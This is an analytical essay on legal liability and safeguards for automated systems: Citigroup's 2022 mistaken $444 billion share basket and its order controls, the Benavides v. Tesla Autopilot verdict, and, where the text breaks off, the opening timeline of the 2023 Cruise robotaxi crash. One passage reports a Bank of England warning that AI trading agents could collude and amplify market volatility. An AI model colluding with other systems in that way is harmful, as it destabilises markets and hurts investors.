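The trader checked the order's size in only one field. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so PTE used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on, a small example of automation bias. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

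The −1 protected nobody, unlike B2C2's invented deep price, and it made a wrong order look right. An error message or a blank field would have been safer.

### What each control stopped

PTE had hard limits, which blocked an order outright, and soft limits, which produced a warning that the trader could override. Orders that passed went to CitiSmart, which carried out the trades.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
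|---|---|---|
| Basket in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| PTE's hard limits blocked | 58 | $248 billion |
| PTE sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart began to trade | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

PTE's hard limits blocked any single share order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but there was no hard limit on the basket as a whole. In principle, 349 orders of just under $2 billion each could have passed the dollar limit with a total of almost $700 billion.

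At 8.56 a.m. PTE displayed a single pop-up with 711 warnings. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of these concerned hard limits, which leaves 646 that the trader could override. The window showed only 18 lines, and PTE did not require the trader to scroll down to see the other 693. It offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader clicked the first.

One of the hidden warnings concerned the basket's total value, which had exceeded a soft limit of $100 million. It was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because PTE lacked the market data to calculate one.

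A second box then asked for final confirmation and correctly showed the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The FCA criticised the design of the first pop-up and argued that good pop-ups make traders pause and reflect. But the second box was short and showed the right total, and it didn't stop the trader either. Someone who has just dismissed hundreds of warnings may not read the next one, so better wording alone might not have helped much.

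CitiSmart rejected seven orders because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. It traded the rest with an algorithm that splits an order into small pieces and spreads them over the day. The FCA found that this algorithm performed as Citigroup expected. The algorithm also limited the damage, because only a small part of the $189 billion reached the market at any one time.

Four automatic controls suspended 242 orders while they were trading. One of these controls, which halted only eight orders, stopped sales of a share once its price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

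The people monitoring the system did worse than the software. Within six seconds CitiSmart had produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that usually monitored these alerts was on leave. The desk covering for it did not pass them on, and spent the next few minutes ringing other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem at 9.31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

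The trader noticed the mistake at 9.07, while checking a colleague's entry on a risk screen, and cancelled the basket at 9.10 after several attempts. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

A competent trader would have compared more than one field and stopped on seeing a total of $196 billion. A human dealer who took the order by telephone would surely have asked whether the caller meant it, since it was more than 7,000 times the intended size.

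### Why obeying the instruction was a breach

UK rules require a firm to have effective systems and controls that "prevent the sending of erroneous orders". A firm cannot defend itself against a breach of this rule by showing that its software sent the order as entered. The PRA also expects order-entry systems "to block erroneous manual input errors", so firms must plan for typing mistakes. It accepted that the trader's mistake was the immediate cause but fined Citigroup for the missing controls. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings and settled with both regulators, so no tribunal tested their reasoning. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

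Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had applied a hard limit to the total value of a basket since May 2013. By the time of the incident, that limit was $4 billion and would have cancelled the whole London basket. Citigroup also had a hard limit that compared an order with a share's average daily trading volume, but in London it covered only orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that this limit, too, would have stopped every order in the basket if it had applied to them. Citigroup's regulators had an easier task than the court in the T. J. Hooper case, because the firm had already taken the precaution elsewhere.

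Citigroup had also received warnings. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate, and that this might let erroneous orders disrupt the market. Three months later a trader on the same desk clicked through a pop-up that mentioned an unexpected price limit, and explained afterwards that such pop-ups appeared often. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately. Nobody had tested what happened downstream when a trader wrongly overrode a warning. Each control could therefore pass verification even though the controls together did not serve their purpose.

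Both regulators based their fines on revenue rather than on the size of the mistaken order. The FCA started with the £480.8 million that the desks using PTE had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its limit. It took 15% of that to reflect the seriousness of the breaches, reduced the result by 45%, partly because of later improvements and the PRA's parallel action, and took off another 30% because the firm settled. The resulting fine was £27,766,200. The PRA took 25% of the business's 2021 revenue of £242 million and made reductions of 20% and then 30%, which resulted in a fine of £33,880,000. The PRA dated the breaches from April 2018, four years before the trader made the mistake.

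The fines compensated nobody, so an investor who sold shares during the brief fall would need a separate claim, probably in negligence, against a firm with which it had no contract. English courts seldom allow such claims for purely financial loss.

### Limits, monitoring and kill switches

The US rule is older than the European ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2010 proposal, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, listed erroneous orders caused by "computer malfunction or human error" among the risks it was meant to address. The final rule, which the Commission adopted that November, requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to prevent such orders. The controls must reject orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, which a warning that the trader can dismiss does not do. But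 the word "reasonably" leaves room for argument about which limits a firm needs, much as in negligence.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, is more detailed. A firm must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before it reaches an exchange, and must cap the number of messages the firm sends. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds. The firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and must keep checking its exposure after trades go through.

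Where a limit is applied matters as much as how high it is set. A trading algorithm splits a huge order into small pieces before sending it to the exchange. Each piece may look normal, so an exchange's limit on single orders could fail to catch the error. The firm has to check the total before the algorithm splits it.

A kill switch helps only after someone notices the problem. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion in just under 14 minutes, an average of about $100 million a minute. At that rate, even if the covering desk had reacted to the alerts and the trader had cancelled the order within two minutes, the firm would have sold about $200 million, more than three times what it intended.

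Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lacked these controls when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Staff had failed to install new code on one of its eight servers, and old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders. Nobody at Knight had asked for those trades, so the firm could not have argued that the system did what it was told. The SEC nevertheless charged it with failings similar to Citigroup's. A legal note on Mondaq lists among them the lack of a check that compared orders leaving Knight's router with those that had entered it. A size limit could have helped both firms, but that check would not have stopped Citigroup's orders, because they matched the instruction.

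### Choosing between a warning and a hard limit

This invented example illustrates when a hard limit is worth having. Suppose a desk enters 220 baskets above $100 million a year, of which 200 are genuine and 20 are typing errors. Seven baskets exceed $4 billion, and five of those are errors. Traders dismiss one in five warnings about errors. A missed error costs $50 million if the basket is above $4 billion and $200,000 if it is smaller. Blocking a genuine basket costs $20,000 in delay.

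| Safeguard | Errors missed | Genuine baskets blocked | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning above $100 million | 4, one of them above $4 billion | 0 | $50.6 million |
| Hard limit at $100 million | 0 | 200 | $4 million |
| Hard limit at $4 billion | 15, all below $4 billion | 2 | $3.04 million |
| Warning above $100 million, hard limit at $4 billion | 3, all below $4 billion | 2 | $0.64 million |

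For baskets of a given size, a hard limit is better than a warning when

m × E × L > G × c

where m is the share of errors that traders wave through, E the number of errors, L the loss from each one missed, G the number of genuine baskets and c the cost of blocking one. Above $4 billion the left side is $50 million and the right side $40,000. Between $100 million and $4 billion the left side is $600,000 and the right side $3.96 million, so a warning is cheaper.

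The example probably overstates how well warnings work, because it keeps m fixed at one in five. m probably rises when most warnings are false alarms, as 200 of the 220 are here. Citigroup's traders had learned to expect pop-ups, and one click dismissed all the soft warnings at once.

Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup gave London a $4 billion basket limit like the one in New York. This would be a loose safeguard on its own, since $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell and nearly three times what the firm sold. Citigroup also cut its hard limit on orders for a single company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million, extended the limit based on trading volume to orders that went through CitiSmart, and lowered the price threshold from 15% back to 5%.

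A hard limit, like a price band, needs a rule for missing data. On 2 May, PTE's soft limit on the basket's total could not display a value, and the same problem might have caused a badly written hard limit to let the basket through. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokers, recommends having substitute data ready, such as the last sale price when the current quote is missing.

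### When the large order is genuine

Traders can fairly object that hard limits stop orders a client needs urgently. A fund may have to sell a huge basket of securities when an index changes, and a bank that cannot hedge during a crash may lose more every minute it waits. Firms are also tempted to loosen limits that interfere too often, which is how Citigroup's 5% threshold became 15% and stayed there.

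Firms deal with this by letting someone other than the trader release the order. The European Commission's regulation allows a firm to submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. For American soft limits, FINRA similarly recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor separately review the reason. It also recommends returning temporarily raised credit limits to their original level.

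This keeps most of the benefit of a hard limit, though the second person can also make mistakes. In the example above, if that person wrongly approved one in every 100 errors above $4 billion, the expected cost would be

5 × 0.01 × $50 million = $2.5 million a year

which is far less than the $50 million from relying on a warning. The estimate assumes that the second person has independent information. Had a supervisor looked only at the field showing −58,000,000, two people would have made the same mistake.

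The arrangement also fails if traders can change the limit themselves. The PRA found that traders had changed a maximum-value control in another Citigroup system about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval. Thirty-one of those changes raised the limit.

### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Recent guidance has mostly explained the existing rules. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) reported on ten firms that trade with their own money and created no new requirements. All ten had adequate checks before trading, but some had not clearly recorded who was responsible for them, and some that used other companies' algorithms did not properly understand how those algorithms had been developed.

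The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed firms' controls in 2024 as a follow-up to the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, where some of Citigroup's orders had traded. In February 2026 it published the resulting guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The guidance is not binding, but the law firm CMS, in its note *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer sets the timing, price or quantity of an order, even when a human approves the order before it goes out. A firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules.

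ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests when they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. A trained model's decisions may be hard to explain, but a limit on order size works without an explanation because it checks the order itself. It can stop a $444 billion sale whether a person typed it or a model chose it.

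A firm's internal limits help much less when many firms' models sell at once and each order is a normal size. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that AI trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The same month, Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026) summarised an article by Lincoln Booth of Oxford on systems that each behave lawfully but together put the market at risk. Booth argues that UK and EU law already covers much of this conduct, including market effects that a firm could foresee, but does not clearly cover a crowd of systems that becomes visible only afterwards.

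## A driver-assistance system and an inattentive driver: Benavides v. Tesla

The people who lost money in the trading cases had all chosen to trade on markets run by software, but Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo had not chosen to use Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On the night of 25 April 2019, they were beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe in Key Largo, Florida, when a Tesla Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit the Tahoe, pushing it into them. Benavides, 22, died, and Angulo, her boyfriend, was severely injured. The Tesla's driver, George McGee, had switched on Autopilot and was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

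In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible and awarded about $243 million against it. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, Electrek (2026) reported. It has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case-tracking page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

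### The last minute of the drive

Autopilot combined cruise control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The car also had a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Engineers class systems like Autopilot as Level 2, meaning they can steer and control speed at the same time but the driver must supervise them constantly.

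Bloom set out the sequence of events in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Away from highways, the cruise control would not exceed 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62, which overrode the speed control but left Autosteer working. The display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. The car crashed 66 seconds later, and during that time it kept steering "as designed", in the order's words. Its software detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with a visual alert.

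McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. A car at 62 miles per hour covers about 91 feet a second, so he had

1,000 ÷ 91 ≈ 11 seconds

in which to look up and stop. Both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The final alert came far too late to help, because in 1.65 seconds the car travelled about 150 feet, roughly the distance it needed to stop even if McGee had braked at once.

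### Two accounts of what Tesla had built

Tesla presented Autopilot as an aid to a driver who remained in charge. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) described it as a hands-on system that left drivers to decide when and where to use it, in line with guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers, the industry's standards body. Tesla had built the emergency braking and collision warning to react to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, but the Tahoe was parked off the road and side-on. The software had detected the Tahoe only in a "shadow mode", which gathered data to develop future features and could not operate the brakes. Tesla also argued that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, as McGee was.

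The plaintiffs complained that Tesla had defined an operational design domain for Autosteer, meaning the conditions it was designed for, but had not enforced it. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. Card Sound Road was a two-lane rural road, mostly unlit, where pedestrians often walked and vehicles often stopped, but McGee could still switch Autosteer on there.

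The plaintiffs also criticized how Tesla monitored drivers. Autopilot measured attention by detecting whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. A driver who ignored too many warnings lost Autosteer, which Tesla called a strikeout, but could restore it by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, often less than ten minutes apart, and had already had one on the drive that ended in the crash. The system detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash, although he spent part of that time looking for his phone. The sensor would therefore have passed verification, because it detected hands correctly, but failed validation, because detecting his hands did not establish that he was watching the road.

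The third complaint concerned the name "Autopilot". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, later concluded that the name suggests a car whose driver is not in control. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. But the name explains this crash less well than the other complaints do. McGee knew that the car was not self-driving, and the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings conceded that she had no study showing that the name confused users. Still, McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would "avoid crashes", so he could have accepted that driving was his job and still expected the car to protect him if he drove badly.

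### The claims that went to trial

Tesla's argument that the car matched its design defeated one claim, for a manufacturing defect. Bloom dismissed that claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from what Tesla had intended. The plaintiffs had argued that she should leave the point open because experts had not settled how to classify mistakes in developing AI software, but she called that argument "specious". She also dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation because Benavides and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla told them.

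The remaining claims were design defect and failure to warn, both under strict liability. Tesla said the warning claim should fail because everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. Bloom thought the jury instead had to consider whether it was equally obvious that a driver should not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had described the system as already safer than a human driver.

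McGee had never read the manual, which would usually end a warning claim in Florida. Bloom let this one continue because a jury could find that Tesla had made the manual hard to reach by putting it on the car's touchscreen. The dashboard messages did not defeat the claim either, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel without mentioning the risk of death or injury, and Florida courts treat such messages as instructions rather than warnings.

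### The arithmetic of 33%

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those from Benavides's death at $59 million, for a total of $129 million.

| | Loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share of the damages, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla. McGee was not a defendant at the trial and had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

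The jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the total judgment to $242.6 million. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, but the parties disagree about which figure to multiply. Bloom used the whole loss, which sets the cap at $387 million. Using only Tesla's share would set it at about $128 million and cut the award by $72 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Tesla should owe no punitive damages, because strict liability requires no fault and Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct close to manslaughter. A Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, Tesla v. Banner, in 2025. If only the punitive award were reversed, Tesla would still be liable for $42.6 million.

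### Why the bystanders were in a stronger position than the driver

If McGee had also been hurt, with losses of $10 million, and had sued Tesla, he would have recovered 33%, or $3.3 million, under the same division of fault. Under a 2023 change in Florida law, he would now recover nothing, because the state bars most claimants who are more than half to blame for their own injuries. Benavides and Angulo bore none of the blame, so nothing was deducted for their own fault.

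What a driver knew and accepted can also weaken his own claim. McGee had agreed to messages about Autosteer's limits before using it, and a manufacturer owes a user no warning of a danger the user already understands. The bystanders had agreed to nothing, and Florida has let bystanders sue manufacturers in strict liability since West v. Caterpillar Tractor (1976), in which a road grader reversed into a woman. California's Supreme Court had gone further in Elmore v. American Motors (1969), reasoning that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect a product or choose a safer one.

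But the bystanders still had to prove a defect. Showing that a Tesla had hit the Tahoe was not enough, and they had no contract, so they could not rely on a promised result the way E.ON did against Højgaard.

### The two tests for a design defect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. Florida claimants can rely on either test or both. A Florida statute requires the jury to consider the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the manufacturer made the product, not when the accident happened.

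Tesla argued that an ordinary consumer could not expect a car to do what no car in the world could do. Its expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from 2019 against the side of a parked vehicle, at night and at about 60 miles per hour. Tesla maintained that none of them could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs objected that the expert had switched off the cars' driver-assistance features. Judge Bloom let the jury hear about the night tests but excluded an easier set that the expert had run in daylight at 25 miles per hour.

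Those tests answer only part of the consumer-expectations case, because most buyers do not know what rival cars can do and form their expectations largely from what the maker tells them. In 2016 Musk said that the radar would detect anything large, metallic or dense and start braking, even if the object were an alien spaceship. A consumer who believed him would have expected the car to brake for the Chevrolet. But the consumer-expectations test gives little guidance for new technology, because ordinary people may have no settled expectation of it.

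The risk-utility test requires comparing designs, and two of the plaintiffs' alternatives already existed. One was geofencing, which restricts a system to approved roads and which General Motors used in Super Cruise. Tesla replied that of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 was geofenced, and that it needed to be because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Cadillac's system depended on maps, while Tesla's followed lane markings. But Tesla's car already limited its cruise speed to 45 miles per hour off highways, so it had some way to distinguish between types of road. The other alternative was a camera that watches the driver's face, which four cars used at the time.

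### A risk-utility comparison with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, owners drive 400 million miles a year with Autosteer on roads outside its design domain. If they steered for themselves, those miles would produce 40 serious crashes, each costing $2 million. Restricting Autosteer to suitable roads would cost $13 million a year in software, upkeep and lost convenience. A camera to monitor drivers would cost $9 million. Nobody is sure whether Autosteer makes these roads more or less dangerous, so the table covers both possibilities. Each total adds the cost of the crashes to the cost of the safeguard.

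| Design | If Autosteer raises crashes to 60 | If Autosteer lowers crashes to 36 |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 60 crashes, $120 million | 36 crashes, $72 million |
| Restricted to suitable roads | 40 crashes, $93 million | 40 crashes, $93 million |
| Camera monitoring | 50 crashes, $109 million | 30 crashes, $69 million |

The restriction is worth its cost when

(A − M) × L > C

where A is the number of crashes with Autosteer, M the number when drivers steer for themselves, L the loss from each crash and C the cost of the restriction. In the middle column the left side is 20 × $2 million = $40 million, well above $13 million. In the last column it is negative, because the restriction would take away a feature that prevents crashes. It breaks even if Autosteer causes 6.5 extra crashes a year.

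So the argument about geofencing is largely about whether A is bigger than M on these roads. Tesla published reports showing that cars on Autopilot were far safer than cars without it, but such figures do not settle the matter unless they compare driving on the same kinds of road. Drivers mostly use these systems on highways, which are safer to begin with. The camera is easier to justify because it keeps whatever benefit Autosteer brings and pays for itself if it prevents five crashes a year.

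Plaintiffs must also show that a better design would have made a difference to the crash. The plaintiffs' other expert, Alan Moore, agreed that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and that McGee could have dropped his phone in any car. The plaintiffs replied that a driver who has to steer for himself is less likely to search the floor. That is plausible, but nobody could prove that McGee would have acted differently.

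The strongest evidence on causation concerned the strikeouts. Moore proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. With 23 strikeouts in three months, McGee would probably have spent many weeks without it. Cummings thought that the suspension policy Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot on the day of the crash. Tesla could have imposed a longer lockout without a camera or map. It only had to change the existing rule, which McGee had learned to get around by stopping for a moment.

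### The case for reversal

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, objects to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The plaintiffs argued that the Model S needed geofencing, driver cameras and braking for hazards outside its lane because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. Tesla might therefore have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance at all, and the Chamber warns that manufacturers will make that choice.

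The Chamber adds that extra features carry risks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. Juries also judge old products by newer ones. An engineer invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, and by 1968 federal rules required seat belts in all new cars. A jury a few years later might have struggled to see a car without them as reasonable. The Chamber would let engineers and regulators decide which features to include.

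Before the trial, the plaintiffs had answered much of this by arguing that a manufacturer has to guard against foreseeable carelessness, and that drivers can be expected to relax when a car steers itself. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had recommended that Tesla and other makers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Requiring a safeguard only in cars with Autopilot is also less odd than the Chamber suggests. Autosteer tempts drivers to stop paying attention, so cars that have it need a safeguard that other cars don't, just as a saw needs a guard because of its blade. Industry custom does not settle what is reasonable either, and in the T. J. Hooper case the court held a tug owner liable despite that defense.

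The Chamber's argument is strongest on emergency braking. Tesla's evidence that no 2019 car would have stopped, and that broader braking would cause false alarms, seems hard to rebut. The Chamber's argument is weaker on restricting Autosteer to suitable roads, because Tesla itself had defined which roads were suitable, and weaker still on the lockout. But Tesla contends that it is entitled to a new trial if any theory put to the jury lacked enough evidence. If Tesla is right, the plaintiffs could lose their verdict because of the braking claim even if their claim about driver monitoring is sound.

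### Malfunction or limit

Cummings testified that the car had malfunctioned, because it detected the obstacles but did not brake or sound an alarm. She could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself, because the systems depended so heavily on one another. McGee also believed that the systems had malfunctioned. Tesla argued that the emergency braking was not designed to activate in that situation and had therefore worked as designed.

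Whether a failure is labeled a malfunction or a design limit matters because American courts often don't require a claimant who proves a malfunction to identify the specific defect. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a court may infer a defect from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from one. A claimant who challenges a design limit has to propose a better design and find experts to defend it.

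Legal scholars disagree about how much liability should depend on this distinction. Mark Geistfeld, in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), keeps it. He would hold manufacturers strictly liable for crashes caused by programming errors, which he treats as malfunctions, and would judge a fully functioning vehicle by the ordinary rules on design and warnings. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), would make manufacturers pay for the injuries highly automated vehicles cause, whether or not the vehicles are defective, once such vehicles are common. Their proposal would not cover a Level 2 car like McGee's.

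A safety feature's failure to prevent a crash cannot be enough to prove that it malfunctioned. An airbag that stays folded in a gentle bump has worked properly, because inflating it would do more harm than good. A braking system that reacted to every possible obstacle would stop for shadows and road signs. But if a manufacturer could call every failure to act a limit of the product, no safety feature could ever malfunction.

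A court needs the manufacturer's description of the system from before the accident, and Tesla had more than one description. In its litigation papers, Tesla said that the collision warning reacted to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. In the manual, it told owners that the system warned them of a high risk of a frontal collision and monitored up to 525 feet ahead, a distance that took almost six seconds to cover at McGee's speed. By the manual's description, the lack of a warning looks like a malfunction. But Tesla also wrote in the manual that various factors could cause missed warnings and that owners should never depend on the warnings. A disclaimer that broad could excuse any failure, so it does little to establish what the system was for.

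The fairest approach is probably to accept a limit only when the manufacturer has told users about it specifically, for example by saying that the system does not react to the side of a stopped vehicle. The Chamber maintains that Tesla's warnings made clear that Autopilot would not prevent a crash like this one. Even so, a clearly disclosed limit would only rule out a malfunction, and the plaintiffs could still argue that the limit was a bad design.

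### The same crash under European law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. McGee's car would come under the older rules of 1985, but the new directive would apply if a manufacturer sold an identical car in Europe in 2027 and the same crash followed.

The Directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a car, as a download or through the cloud. A firm that supplied only the driving software could therefore be liable alongside the carmaker. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. American courts are still deciding whether to treat chatbots as products, but the question did not arise in Benavides because the product was a car.

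Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Because the test is what a person is "entitled" to expect, a court asks what the public at large can fairly demand, not what McGee believed. It must consider how the maker presented the product and how people will foreseeably use it. The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, give a machine user's lack of concentration as an example of foreseeable misuse. A maker cannot cure a defect just by listing dangers. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, the court must also consider its failure to do so. A court could therefore give weight to the failure of the emergency braking without first deciding whether it was a malfunction. In the maker's favour, the existence of a better product is not enough to prove a defect.

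The reference to legal requirements could decide the case. Since July 2026, EU vehicle rules have required new cars to warn distracted drivers, a feature that was unusual in 2019. A 2027 car that checked only for hands on the wheel would probably breach those rules.

### Presumptions that help a claimant

A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts have to presume some of these in certain situations. They must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm that occurred, which would cover the missing distraction warning. They must also do so if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. The plaintiffs in Benavides accused Tesla of withholding or destroying crash data in bad faith. Bloom rejected the accusation, but under the Directive a refusal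 to disclose could count against the manufacturer whatever its motive.

Another presumption covers damage from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. The presumption would help the claimant little here, because Autosteer kept the car in its lane and the manufacturer would produce a specification showing that the brakes were not supposed to react. A malfunction that can be seen only by comparing an internal specification with a manual is hardly obvious. In general, the better a manufacturer can prove that its system ran as designed, the less this presumption helps the claimant.

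The presumption for complex cases suits these facts better. A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant shows that this is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because the technology is complex. Cummings could not say which system had failed, which is the kind of difficulty the rule addresses. A court must also presume causation when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. One would expect poor driver monitoring to lead to crashes with distracted drivers. The manufacturer could rebut either presumption, for instance with data showing that McGee would have crashed anyway.

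### Old knowledge, full compensation and late laws

The manufacturer could try the development-risk defence, which protects it if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is narrower than Tesla's argument about industry practice because it depends on what people could have known rather than on what other carmakers did, and investigators had described the risk of unrestricted use in 2017. The relevant period also continues for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, including through software updates, whereas under Florida's statute only the time of manufacture matters. A carmaker that can quickly change a lockout rule would find it hard to rely on what it knew when it sold the car. Member states that already exclude the defence may keep doing so, but any new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of product, serve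 the public interest and be proportionate.

The largest difference for Benavides's family and Angulo would be the division of fault. Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. Tesla would owe them the whole loss, which on the Miami jury's figures would be $129 million instead of $42.6 million, and could then try to recover a share from McGee. European courts, however, usually award much less for pain and grief, and the Directive does not provide for punitive damages. If McGee were the claimant, a court could reduce or refuse his compensation because of his own fault.

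Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, someone injured there by a new car would have to rely on existing national law, because a private claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. Judges must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording allows.

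## A robotaxi's pull-over manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian: Cruise, 2023

The Miami jury put two-thirds of the blame on the Tesla's driver, but the robotaxi that ran over a woman in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had no driver. It belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that both developed the driving software and ran the taxi service. A human-driven Nissan hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then pulled forward towards the side of the road with her underneath.

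Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how it had dealt with regulators after the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted, in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licensed Cruise's paid rides. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the firm wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions. The regulators' documents agree with the two reports on the main facts of the crash.

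### Nine seconds

At about 9.29 p.m. the two cars were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When it turned green, both drove towards an empty crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman then entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour without braking and carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds. Its driver later fled.

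| Seconds from the robotaxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, with the car about 21.5 feet short of the point of contact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer away |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again |
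| 5.8 | Its software registers abnormal wheel rotation and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |
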